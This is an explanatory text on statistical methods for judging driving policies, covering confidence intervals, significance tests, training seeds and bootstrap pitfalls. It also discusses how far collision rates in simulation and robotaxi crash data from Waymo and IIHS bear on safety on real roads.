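A hundred test runs spread over five policies give more information about a training method than 10,000 test runs of one policy. A researcher who claims that one training method beats another therefore needs several training seeds as well as enough test runs. An operator choosing between two finished policies can ignore σ and needs only enough test runs.

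In Xie and Liu's junction experiment, one algorithm had 79 collisions and the other had 20, a difference far too large to be explained by chance in the test runs. But each algorithm was tested with only five trained policies. If one poor policy caused most of the 79 collisions, training five new policies could reverse the order.

### Intervals for success and collision rates

A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for a true rate. If researchers repeated the test many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The simplest formula for a share p of n independent runs is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). This formula works badly for rare events. For policy B's two collisions in 100 runs, it gives an interval from −0.7% to 4.7%, even though a collision rate cannot be negative.

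The Wilson interval avoids this problem. With z = 1.96, it is:

centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z / (1 + z²/n) × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 90% (82.6% to 94.5%) | 75% (65.7% to 82.5%) |
| Collision rate | 8% (4.1% to 15.0%) | 2% (0.6% to 7.0%) |

The success intervals do not quite overlap, but the collision intervals do. Two intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference is clear, so it is better to examine the difference directly.

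Fisher's exact test does this by taking the total number of events as given. The two policies had 35 unsuccessful runs between them, 10 for A and 25 for B. If the policies were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. They also had ten collisions, split 8 to 2, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 10% of the time. The difference in success rate is therefore statistically significant at the usual 5% level, but the difference in collision rate is not.

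The two collision rates may still differ. A 95% interval for the difference, built from the Wilson intervals, runs from 0.3 percentage points in A's favour to 13 in B's. B had the lower collision rate in the test runs, but the data are compatible with anything from no advantage to a very large one.

### Runs needed to detect a difference

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates p₁ and p₂ at the 5% level, each policy needs roughly this many runs:

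n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The number 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and 0.84 to the 80% chance.

| True rates | Runs needed per policy |
|---|---|
| Success 90% and 75% | about 100 |
| Collisions 8% and 2% | about 200 |
| Collisions 8% and 4% | about 550 |
| Collisions 2% and 1% | about 2,300 |
| Collisions 0.2% and 0.1% | about 23,500 |

If the true collision rates of A and B are 8% and 2%, 100 runs each give at best an even chance of detecting the difference. To detect it reliably, each needs about 200 runs, or 240 with the stricter Fisher's test. Halving a collision rate is harder to detect when collisions are rarer. If both rates are ten times lower, the comparison needs about ten times as many runs.

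### No collisions in 50 runs

A test without any collisions does not show that the collision rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of n independent runs without a collision is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest rate that would still produce such a clean test 5% of the time is:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Wu and colleagues used 50 runs in each scenario. If a policy has no collisions in 50 runs, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on its collision rate is 5.8%. A policy that crashes once in every 17 drives would complete 50 runs without a collision about one time in 20. The approximation 3/n, where n is the number of runs, gives a limit of 6%.

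Showing that a policy collides in fewer than 1% of runs takes 299 runs without a collision, and showing a rate below 0.1% takes 2,995. Safety tests on public roads need so many miles for the same reason.

The bound is even looser for small experiments. In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) tested seven driving agents in CARLA on a road narrowed or blocked by two parked cars. When the gap was too narrow to pass, three agents stopped in front of it in all 12 runs, and a fourth stopped in 11. If the 12 runs count as independent, an agent that stopped in all of them could still fail to stop up to 22% of the time, so the single failure is no evidence that the fourth agent is worse. Two other agents never stopped and hit the parked cars in all 12 runs, which is plenty of runs to distinguish them from the agents that always stopped.

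### Testing both policies on the same scenarios

Researchers can compare two policies more precisely with the same number of runs by testing both on identical scenarios. Scenarios where both policies collide, or where neither does, don't show which is better, so McNemar's test uses only the scenarios where exactly one collides. If the policies are equally good, each is equally likely to be the one that collides.

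Suppose that A and B had driven the same 100 scenarios. The totals of 8 and 2 collisions could come from three different patterns:

| Scenarios where both collide | Only A collides | Only B collides | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 7 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 0.03 |

The p-value is the probability that two equally good policies would produce a split at least this uneven. If B had collided only in scenarios where A also collided, the difference would be significant at the 5% level with no extra runs. Readers can't tell from totals alone how many collisions the two policies share, so researchers should release the result of every scenario.

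*Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) uses paired tests, with the same routes and seeds for every model in a comparison. It runs 100 episodes per configuration in familiar conditions and 100 in unfamiliar ones. It also applies the Holm correction, which guards against false discoveries when a study makes many comparisons. With m comparisons, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/m, the next below 0.05/(m − 1), and so on.

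Pairing helps less when the simulator does not repeat a scenario exactly. Bulat and colleagues found that a fixed seed does not reproduce a run in CARLA, so they treat repeated runs as separate random draws. In *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL*, supplying a seed did not reproduce the starting states in Bullet, a physics simulator, so its Bullet test episodes are also random draws. The same paper's 50 MetaDrive test episodes per run are deterministic, with fixed seeds, fixed traffic and a fresh copy of the simulator for each episode.

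### Repeated scenes

All these formulas assume independent runs, but many benchmarks reuse scenes. If each scene appears m times and its results have a correlation of ρ, then n runs are worth only about this many independent ones:

effective runs = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The 228 roadworks routes of Sahu and colleagues, for example, are 76 layouts, each in three kinds of weather. If the weather made no difference to the result, the 228 routes would provide only as much information as 76 independent routes. If results for the same layout in different weather had a correlation of 0.5, they would provide as much as 114.

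Sahu and colleagues kept the weather versions of each layout together when they estimated the uncertainty. They drew 64 layouts at random from the 64 in that analysis, allowing repeats, recalculated the difference in driving score, and repeated this 10,000 times. BF++'s average lead over SimLingo was 5 points, with a p-value of about 0.20. Resampling individual routes would have treated every change of weather as a new road layout and probably made the lead look more certain than it was.

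### Identical agents with different scores

Repeating a test with the same agent directly measures how much its score varies by chance from test to test. When Zimmerlin and colleagues submitted identical agents to the CARLA leaderboard more than once in 2024, the driving scores differed by more than 1 point. Their scores were between 5 and 6, so the difference was about a fifth of the total.

They removed about half the training frames, keeping mainly those where the correct speed or steering changed, and their leaderboard driving score rose from 5.2 to 5.6. They describe this as a slight improvement, but 0.4 points is well within the variation between identical submissions, so the result does not show that removing the frames helped, or even that it did no harm.

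Their tests on 400 short routes are more convincing. They trained each version with three seeds, and dropping a weighting scheme for rare speeds raised the driving score from 82 ± 1 to 85 ± 0, a gain several times the spread between seeds. Zimmerlin and colleagues recommend using several seeds before drawing strong conclusions from their results.

### How many training seeds

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls reporting a single seed "an anecdote" rather than evaluation. The seed affects the network's initial parameters, the agent's exploration and the order in which it revisits past experience. Some variation remains even with a fixed seed because graphics processors do not always carry out calculations in the same order. In one task in *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL*, the returns of paired training reruns differed by up to 47%.

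With k seeds, an average score x̄ and a standard deviation s between seeds, the usual interval is:

x̄ ± t × s/√k

The multiplier t is larger for small samples because a few seeds give a poor estimate of s.

| Training seeds | t | Half-width of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | 2.5 × s |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.2 × s |
| 10 | 2.26 | 0.7 × s |

Going from three seeds to five halves the interval, which makes the fourth and fifth seeds unusually good value.

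Khanzada and Kwon (2026), in *Dreaming Across Towns*, apply this method to reinforcement learning. They trained agents in two CARLA towns and tested them in two others, using five seeds and 60 episodes per town. They treat each seed, rather than each episode, as the independent unit. In the harder town, their method succeeded in 36.6% of episodes (30.5% to 42.7%), against 29.5% (27.6% to 31.4%) for the best rival. These intervals overlap slightly, but the average difference between agents with the same seed was 7.1 percentage points, with an interval of 2.6 to 11.6.

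The intervals account for randomness in training but not for the choice of routes. All the episodes in each town come from six routes, in the same weather and without other traffic, so another six routes could give quite different rates. The published figures also don't entirely fit the design, because one variant has a success rate of 0.1% and the lowest nonzero rate possible in 300 episodes is 0.33%.

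Changing the random seed used in training sometimes has little effect on the score. The planner in *CLOVER* (2026) varied by less than 0.02 points between three seeds on the NAVSIM benchmark, which gives a trained model the same score every time. That justifies the paper's single-run results on NAVSIM, but it is little evidence about CARLA, where a small difference in steering can change everything the car meets afterwards.

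### Interquartile means and bootstrap intervals

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) is the standard reference on this problem. At the time, most papers relied on 3 to 10 training runs per task. The researchers ran five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then repeatedly drew small groups from the 100 runs to see how much a typical paper's result would vary. Reliably detecting a 25% improvement in the median score, which was the usual summary, took 25 runs, and detecting a 10% improvement took 100.

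They recommend the interquartile mean instead. It discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest, so it needs fewer runs than the median and is less sensitive to extreme scores than the mean. Suppose eight training runs produce success rates of 20, 78, 80, 82, 84, 85, 86 and 90%. The mean is 75.6%, and the interquartile mean, which uses only the middle four, is 82.8%.

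That robustness is a drawback for driving, because the interquartile mean leaves out one of the eight training runs, whose policy fails four times out of five. Researchers who use the interquartile mean should also show every run, which Agarwal and colleagues recommend anyway.

They also recommend bootstrap intervals. A computer draws a new sample from the training runs, allowing repeats, and recalculates the average. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the averages form the interval. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) likewise suggests the bootstrap as the default, but warns that it generally needs more data than the t interval to give a narrow interval.

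A 95% bootstrap interval is unreliable with only three runs of a single task. There are 27 equally likely ways to draw three runs from three with replacement, and one of them consists entirely of the lowest score. That is 3.7% of the draws, more than the 2.5% that the interval cuts off at each end, so the interval runs from the lowest score to the highest. If scores are spread symmetrically around their true mean, all three fall on the same side of it a quarter of the time, so the interval contains the true mean only 75% of the time.

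Agarwal and colleagues reduce this problem by combining many games and resampling the runs separately within each one. This works because they train a new agent for every game. Driving researchers usually test one policy in many towns or scenarios, and a bad seed can lower its score in all of them. They should therefore resample whole policies, each with all its results, because resampling each town separately would treat one unlucky training run as several independent ones.

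### MOVER's three seeds and 47 collisions

The driving study *MOVER* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, November 2026) illustrates most of these difficulties. It proposes a method for planners that learn from recorded drives, not by reinforcement learning. The method gives extra weight to parts of the scene that such planners may neglect because nothing is moving there, such as the spot where a pedestrian is waiting to cross.

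For the closed-loop test, the researchers added MOVER to an existing planner, trained it with three seeds and ran each version on Bench2Drive's 220 routes. The control had the same added components but gave every part of the scene equal weight.

| Training seed | MOVER's driving score | Control's driving score | Difference | Extra routes completed successfully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.61 | 96.25 | 0.36 | 2 |
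| 1 | 95.83 | 95.48 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 2 | 97.12 | 96.02 | 1.10 | 5 |
| Average | 96.52 | 95.92 | 0.60 | 2.7 |

MOVER won with all three seeds, but if the two methods were equally good, one of them would still win all three a quarter of the time. The t interval for the average difference runs from −0.47 to 1.67 points, which includes zero. A bootstrap interval would run from 0.35 to 1.10 and wrongly suggest a clear win. With five seeds and the same average and spread, the t interval would be about 0.1 to 1.1. Two more training runs of each version might have settled the question, although three differences give only a rough estimate of the spread.

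The choice of baseline matters as much as the seeds. The original planner's published average is 96.34, which is 0.18 points below MOVER's, but the same planner scored 95.35 when Li and colleagues ran it. The 0.99-point difference between those two results is larger than MOVER's average gain over the control.

The open-loop test covers 5,119 moments from real drives and checks each planned path for a collision 1, 2 and 3 seconds ahead, which makes 15,357 checks. MOVER's paths had 18 collisions and the control's had 29, so MOVER had 38% fewer. If the two were equally good, each of the 47 collisions would be equally likely to come from either, and a split at least this uneven would occur 14% of the time (p = 0.14).

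Even this p-value is too low because the pairs are not independent. One bad path can collide at both 2 and 3 seconds, and neighbouring moments show almost the same scene. Counting only the collisions at 3 seconds removes part of this overlap and leaves 23 against 14, with a p-value of about 0.19. The researchers also trained each version only once for this test, so neither p-value accounts for chance differences between training runs.

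Li and colleagues acknowledge these problems and do not claim a statistically significant reduction in collisions. If the true ratio is 29 to 18, they would need about 140 independent collisions, three times as many as they observed, to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

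## What a collision rate in simulation says about safety on the road

With enough runs, researchers can measure a policy's collision rate in a simulator very precisely, but this does not give an equally precise estimate of its collision rate on the road. Human drivers crash so rarely that most simulated tests are far too short to compare a policy with them. The simulator may also differ from real traffic in ways that more runs cannot correct.

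### Kilometres tested and kilometres between crashes

Most tests of driving policies cover less distance than a commuter drives in a month. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) tested a policy on nuPlan and on Waymax, a simulator built on recorded traffic. This is one of the largest tests, and its results are in the last two rows of the table. Each scenario covers less than 100 metres.

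| Simulated test | Total distance |
|---|---|
| 50 left turns, as in the tests of Wu and colleagues | about 1 km |
| Bench2Drive, 220 routes | about 33 km |
| nuPlan, 1,118 scenarios | under 112 km |
| Waymax, 44,097 scenarios | under 4,410 km |

Human drivers go much further between crashes. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, compares its own cars against the benchmark rates listed below for "Waymo's cities". Cusumano-Towner and colleagues quote the San Francisco rate from a study of human ride-hailing drivers by Flannagan, Leslie and colleagues (2023), *Establishing a crash rate benchmark using large-scale naturalistic human ridehail data*.

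| Event | Average human distance per event |
|---|---|
| Any crash, San Francisco | 24,800 km |
| Crash with a reported injury, Waymo's cities | 430,000 km |
| Police-reported crash, whole United States | 490,000 km |
| Crash in which an airbag opens, Waymo's cities | 1.0 million km |
| Crash with a serious injury or death, Waymo's cities | 7.7 million km |
| Death, whole United States | 148 million km |

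Injury crashes look more frequent than police-reported crashes only because the injury figure comes from busy city streets and includes an estimate of unreported crashes. Even the Waymax test covers only about 1% of the average distance human drivers in Waymo's cities travel between injury crashes. Both a policy as safe as those drivers and one ten times as dangerous would almost certainly finish the test without causing an injury.

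### 275 million miles without a death

The bound for tests without a collision also works for distance. If events occur independently at a constant rate, the distance that a fleet must drive without one, to show with 95% confidence that its rate is below a given human rate, is:

miles needed = −ln(0.05) / human rate ≈ 3 / human rate

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, calculated that autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate is no higher than the rate on American roads, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

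| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed with no event | Miles needed to show a 20% improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

The figures in the last column are much larger because they assume a fleet that has crashes and is only slightly better than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving alone before they put cars on the road, and would need other methods as well.

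In its replies to this kind of argument, Waymo stresses the size of the improvement, since a large difference takes fewer miles to detect than a small one. If a fleet cut deaths by 80%, about 580 million miles would give it a better than 80% chance of showing an improvement over human drivers, by the same one-sided standard of 95% confidence. That is roughly a nineteenth of the 11 billion miles needed for a 20% improvement, and a large taxi fleet can drive it in a few years.

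Researchers can also estimate safety without counting deaths. Less severe crashes are common enough to measure, though a fleet that has fewer of them may not have proportionally fewer deaths. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the one who had to respond. These simulations are useful evidence about the crashes people have, but they cannot reveal new kinds of crash that only an automated car would cause.

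### Steps between a simulated rate and a real one

A policy's collision rate on the road depends on how often it meets each kind of situation and how likely it is to crash there:

collisions per km = f₁c₁ + f₂c₂ + f₃c₃ + …

Here f is the number of times a situation occurs per kilometre and c is the chance of a collision each time. A simulated test estimates the c values, but the f values have to come from real traffic.

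Suppose a policy meets one ordinary junction per kilometre and crashes at one in a million of them. It also meets a sudden cut-in every 1,000 kilometres and crashes in 1% of those. It would crash about once every 91,000 kilometres, with about nine in ten crashes happening during cut-ins. In a city where drivers cut in every 100 kilometres, the same policy would crash about once every 9,900 kilometres. In a test where half the runs contain a cut-in, it would crash in about 0.5% of runs. These rates differ only because the policy meets cut-ins at different frequencies, so converting a collision rate from hand-picked dangerous scenes into a rate per road kilometre requires knowing how often such scenes occur on the road.

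The c values can be wrong too, because simulated road users may not behave like people. Cornelisse and colleagues tested self-play policies among copies of themselves and among replayed human drivers. The version without human data collided in 1.0% of runs among its copies and 2.7% among the human recordings. The version with 30 hours of human data collided in 0.0% of runs among its copies and 1.4% among the human recordings. Some of those collisions were the fault of recorded cars that could not brake, but the policy itself caused more than half, and testing only among copies would not have revealed them.

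A collision rate in simulation can also leave out crashes caused by sensor errors. Many reinforcement learning agents receive the exact position and speed of every nearby vehicle, while a real car has to estimate them from cameras, radar or laser scanners, which can miss a pedestrian in the dark. A policy that avoids every pedestrian included in its input may still hit one that the cameras missed.

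Even a correct collision rate may be a poor measure of harm, because a few severe crashes cause much of the harm. In the figures Kalra and Paddock used, there was one death for every 174 reported crashes. The US Department of Transportation valued a life at $11.6 million, which puts the harm from those deaths alone at about $67,000 per reported crash. A policy could halve its collisions by scraping fewer parked cars and still do more harm overall if it became slightly more likely to hit a cyclist at speed.

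Reusing the same test scenarios weakens the evidence further. Suppose developers try 20 versions of a policy, all with a true collision rate of 5%, on 100 scenarios each. If the results are independent, the best version will record two collisions or fewer about 92% of the time. The developers would then report a rate of 2% or less for a policy that is no better than the others. They can also tune the policy to those scenarios, which lowers the measured rate without making similar scenes on the road any safer. Scenarios the developers have never seen avoid both problems, but only the first time they are used.

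Despite these weaknesses, some tests are better than others. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the move from open-loop comparisons with recorded paths to replayed traffic, reactive simulation and road tests, and concludes that distance from a recorded path gives only limited evidence of safe driving. Reactive simulation gives better evidence and is very good at finding faults. A policy that often hits pedestrians in a reasonable simulator is not ready for a street, but a low collision rate in the same simulator is much weaker evidence that a policy is ready.

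### Trips that succeed and still endanger people

Success rate is even less informative about road safety, because human drivers almost always arrive. If an average trip is 5 miles long, a driver with the human injury crash rate in Waymo's cities finishes 99.998% of trips without an injury crash, and a driver with ten times that crash rate finishes 99.98%. A researcher would need tens of thousands of trips to tell the two apart, but most papers report success rates to the nearest percentage point on a few hundred.

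Success rate also leaves out the effects on people outside the vehicle, who bear much of the risk. It records whether the vehicle reached its destination, so a car that forces a cyclist to swerve or makes the driver behind brake hard still counts as a success if it arrives.

### Near misses

Near misses are far more frequent than crashes, so researchers hope to learn about safety from them without waiting for anyone to be hurt. Two measures are common. Time to collision applies to a vehicle that is closing in on another, and gives the time until they touch if neither changes speed or direction:

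time to collision = gap / (speed of the car behind − speed of the car in front)

A car driving at 15 metres per second, 20 metres behind one driving at 10, has a time to collision of 4 seconds. Analysts often treat values below about 1.5 seconds as conflicts.

Post-encroachment time applies to paths that cross:

post-encroachment time = time when the second road user enters the shared area − time when the first one leaves it

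If a pedestrian steps out of a car's path at 10.0 seconds and the car reaches the same spot at 11.2 seconds, the post-encroachment time is 1.2 seconds.

Time to collision and post-encroachment time each miss some dangerous driving. A car following 2 metres behind another at the same motorway speed has no finite time to collision, because the gap is not closing. A car that brakes hard and stops just short of a crossing has no post-encroachment time, because it never enters the shared area. Cornelisse and colleagues' policy that drives through narrow gaps between vehicles could score well on both measures if it passes beside the vehicles without crossing their paths.

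The evidence that near-crashes predict crashes is mixed. *Near Crashes as Crash Surrogate for Naturalistic Driving Studies* (Guo, Klauer and colleagues, 2010) used data from a study that filmed about 100 cars for a year and recorded 69 crashes and 761 near-crashes. Drivers and conditions with more near-crashes tended to have more crashes. Including near-crashes made risk estimates more precise, but it also tended to understate the danger of risky behaviour.

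The evidence that near misses predict crashes is weaker when the near misses are simulated. *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model and Validation* (Gettman, Pu and colleagues, 2008) simulated 83 real junctions and compared the number of near misses, or conflicts, at each one with its actual crash record. Simulated conflicts explained 41% of the variation in crashes between junctions, while a model that used only traffic volume explained 68%. The simulation also produced too few conflicts between vehicles whose paths crossed, such as a left-turning car and oncoming traffic.

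That study simulated human traffic, and its ratio of conflicts to crashes may not hold for a learned policy. An automated car with fast reactions might pass close to others safely, while one with poor perception might crash without any earlier near misses because it failed to detect the obstacle. Near-miss rates are most useful for comparing two similar policies in the same traffic and for choosing which drives a person should review.

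### Oversampling danger and correcting for it

Ordinary simulated traffic wastes most of its computing time on uneventful driving. Accelerated testing makes dangerous events more frequent and then corrects the result for the change. If p is the probability of a scenario in real traffic and q is its probability in the test, each crash counts with weight p/q:

estimated crash rate = (sum of p/q over all runs that crash) / number of runs

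Suppose a dangerous cut-in occurs in one in 10,000 real drives, and the policy crashes in 2% of drives with a cut-in and never otherwise. Its true rate is two crashes per million drives. A million ordinary simulated drives would produce about two crashes, too few for a precise estimate. If half the simulated drives contained a cut-in, 2,000 drives would produce about 20 crashes, each with a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. The estimated rate would be 20 × 0.0002 / 2,000, or two crashes per million drives.

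Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, applied this principle by using reinforcement learning to train the surrounding vehicles to decide when to do something dangerous. Critical moments are so rare that the vehicles would learn little from them in ordinary training, so the researchers removed the uneventful steps from the training data and joined the critical ones. They then tested a real automated car on closed tracks, where it reacted to simulated vehicles as if they were on the road around it. The method measured the crash rate 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary simulated traffic would have.

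*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025), from the same university, later built the approach into a proposed safety test for automated vehicles and applied it to Autoware, an open-source driving system. Autoware passed 6 of 14 basic scenarios. Its estimated rate of three crashes per 1,000 miles was about 1,000 times the human rate, a gap large enough to be convincing even if the traffic model is fairly inaccurate.

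A low collision rate in simulation would need more support before it could show that a car is safe on the road. If real drivers cut in ten times as often as the traffic model assumes, the corrected crash rate in the example is ten times too low. A danger that the model never generates, such as a mattress falling off a lorry, adds nothing to the estimate however many simulations researchers run. Accelerated testing avoids the long wait for rare events, but it relies just as heavily on the simulator's model of how often they occur.

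### Three million kilometres between incidents

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple trained a driving policy entirely by self-play for 1.6 billion kilometres in their own simulator, GIGAFLOW. In a long test afterwards, each simulated vehicle drove on average more than 3 million kilometres, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, before an incident.

The researchers compare this with one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres for American drivers, which would make the policy nearly four times better. But the human figure counts each crash once, even though a crash involves 1.8 vehicles on average, while the simulated figure follows a single vehicle. Each American driver is involved in a police-reported crash about every 490,000 kilometres, so on paper the policy is about six times better. The researchers also quote a San Francisco figure of one crash per 24,800 kilometres, which would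 make the policy about 120 times better.

None of these ratios compares driving under the same conditions, because driving in the test was easier than on a road. All the other vehicles used the same policy, set to prioritise safety, so the traffic included no drunk, distracted or impatient people. The test also reduced the random disturbances to the vehicles' motion and let the policy act more often than in training. The policy received the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles directly instead of working them out from camera images. Training included some erratic drivers, such as vehicles that braked for no reason or did not see others, but the reported distance comes from the safer setting.

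The same policy's results in other simulators show how much depends on the setting.

| Test | Collisions | Distance per collision |
|---|---|---|
| GIGAFLOW, all vehicles set to prioritise safety | not given separately | over 3 million km per incident |
| Waymax | 187 in 44,097 scenarios | under 24 km |
| nuPlan | 15 in 1,118 scenarios | under 7.5 km |

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues watched all the collisions in the lower two rows and judged that most were not their policy's fault. In Waymax, they judged only five of the 187 to be both avoidable and caused by the policy, and in nuPlan they found none that it caused. Many scenarios began with two road users already overlapping, and in others the simulated traffic swerved into the car. They published the videos, so other researchers can check these judgements. But even five collisions in Waymax amount to one in less than 900 kilometres, and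 the total distance in nuPlan was too short to rule out one every 40 kilometres. The scenes also contain more interaction than average driving, so these figures do not give the collision rate on the road.

At very low collision rates, bugs in the simulator become a source of error. The researchers found that rare bugs, such as gaps of under a millimetre in the digital road surface, eventually caused most of the recorded collisions and departures from the road. They fixed these by watching recordings and retraining, so a figure of 3 million kilometres depends on how well people have debugged the simulator as well as on how well the policy drives.

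The study shows that self-play can produce a policy that drives among copies of itself for a very long time without trouble and also does well on benchmarks whose recorded drives it never trained on. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say that such policies must be transferred from simulation to reality before anyone can make claims about the physical world. According to *SPACeR* (2025), one obstacle to that transfer is that policies trained by self-play can drift away from human behaviour and become hard for people to predict.

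### Crash rates on public roads

Driverless taxis now provide evidence about safety on the road that simulation cannot. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. On 24 September, Waymo (2026) announced results comparing its cars' crashes with human crashes in the same areas. The company takes its own crashes from reports that federal rules require it to file, and the human crashes from police records.

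| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79% to 85%) |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 | 82% (77% to 85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 | 95% (85% to 99%) |

The counts follow from Waymo's published rates and reductions. The intervals come from the exact Poisson method applied to Waymo's crashes, with the human rate treated as known, so they cover chance variation but not errors in the benchmark. Even the interval for serious injuries, which is based on only three crashes, excludes reductions below 85%.

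Deaths are still too rare for a separate comparison. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about three deaths over 271 million miles. Even with no deaths, that distance would fall just short of the 275 million miles needed for the comparison. Waymo says that it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes and includes them in the serious injury category.

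An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), reached a similar conclusion from earlier data. The IIHS is an American research body funded by insurers. Its researchers used crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people.

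That is a reduction of 68%, with an interval of roughly 60% to 76% that accounts only for chance. For crashes with injuries, IIHS found a reduction of 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. Waymo had 76% fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where it had driven little.

No comparable figures exist for Waymo's competitors. Companies must report their crashes to the federal regulator, but not the miles they drive. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, two other robotaxi companies, but could not calculate a crash rate for either. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily. Its record is therefore evidence about Waymo, but weak evidence about automated cars in general or policies trained by reinforcement learning.

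### Reporting thresholds, road mix and fault

When Waymo's fleet had passed 170 million miles, the transport journalist Andrew Hawkins reported that some safety advocates consider the company's data incomplete. Several of the possible objections can be checked numerically.

Waymo has to report even very minor contact, while people report far less. In 41% of Waymo's reported crashes with vehicles or objects, no vehicle's velocity changed by as much as 1 mile per hour. Comparing all reported crashes would make Waymo look much more dangerous than it is, so both studies restrict the comparison. For injury crashes, Waymo also raises the human rate on the assumption that people leave 32% of them unreported. This adjustment favours Waymo, but without it the expected number of injury crashes falls from 1,024 to about 700, and the reduction is still 74%.

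The serious injury count has a different weakness. Waymo relies on police reports to confirm how serious an injury was and marks a case as "unknown" if it doesn't have the report. If three more crashes turned out to be serious, the count would double to six, and the reduction would fall from 95% to 90%.

It is harder to settle whether the mix of roads skews the comparison. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. Waymo replies that it compares them with human driving on the same types of road, excludes motorways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. This makes the comparison fairer for those streets, but the result still does not cover motorways, country roads or snow. Waymo also has no data on human mileage by time of day, so it cannot adjust for late-night driving.

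The weighting may also explain part of the difference between the San Francisco figures, where Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes and IIHS reports 35% fewer police-reportable ones. The two figures don't contradict each other, because they cover different kinds of crash and different years. But a single city's figure warrants more caution than the overall reduction in injuries, on which the two studies agree.

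Waymo now drives nearly half of its California miles without a passenger, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). An empty car has nobody inside to injure, which could lower the rate of injury crashes even if the cars drove no more safely. But it cannot explain the 93% reduction in crashes that injure pedestrians, and crashes in which an airbag opens fell by as much as injury crashes did.

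Empty miles affect the crash rate more through the denominator. If half of Waymo's miles were empty, it would have about 1.3 injury crashes per million passenger-carrying miles, twice the published rate. That is still 64% below the human benchmark per mile driven. A city planner who wants to know how switching from private cars to robotaxis would affect injuries should use the smaller reduction, because robotaxis have to drive empty miles to provide the service.

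Fault is less of a problem than in simulation, because Waymo counts every crash in which another road user or object touches one of its moving cars, whoever caused it. If a Waymo stops for no good reason and another car runs into it, the crash counts. Such stops could be one reason why front-to-rear crashes fell the least. Injury crashes of this type fell by 48%, to 88, while injury crashes between vehicles at junctions fell by 96%. The published totals do not show how often the Waymo was the car in front.

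Insurance claims are a rough measure of responsibility for crashes. In a 25-million-mile study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo itself, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. Compared with people driving recent models, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so modern equipment explains little of the difference.

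The human benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. This is the right comparison for estimating how the cars affect safety on today's roads, but it does not show that they drive better than a sober and attentive person. Nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive, so their crash rate per mile can't be calculated.

### School buses that the crash counts missed

A self-driving car can have a low crash rate and still have a serious fault. American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In September 2025, a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo driving around such a bus, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator, opened an investigation the following month. By late November, the school district in Austin had counted 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars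 since the start of the school year. The district said that during one of them, a child who had just crossed was still in the road.

Waymo changed its software in November and issued a recall covering about 3,000 cars in December. The district reported that some passes happened after Waymo said it had made changes. In January 2026, the National Transportation Safety Board began its own investigation.

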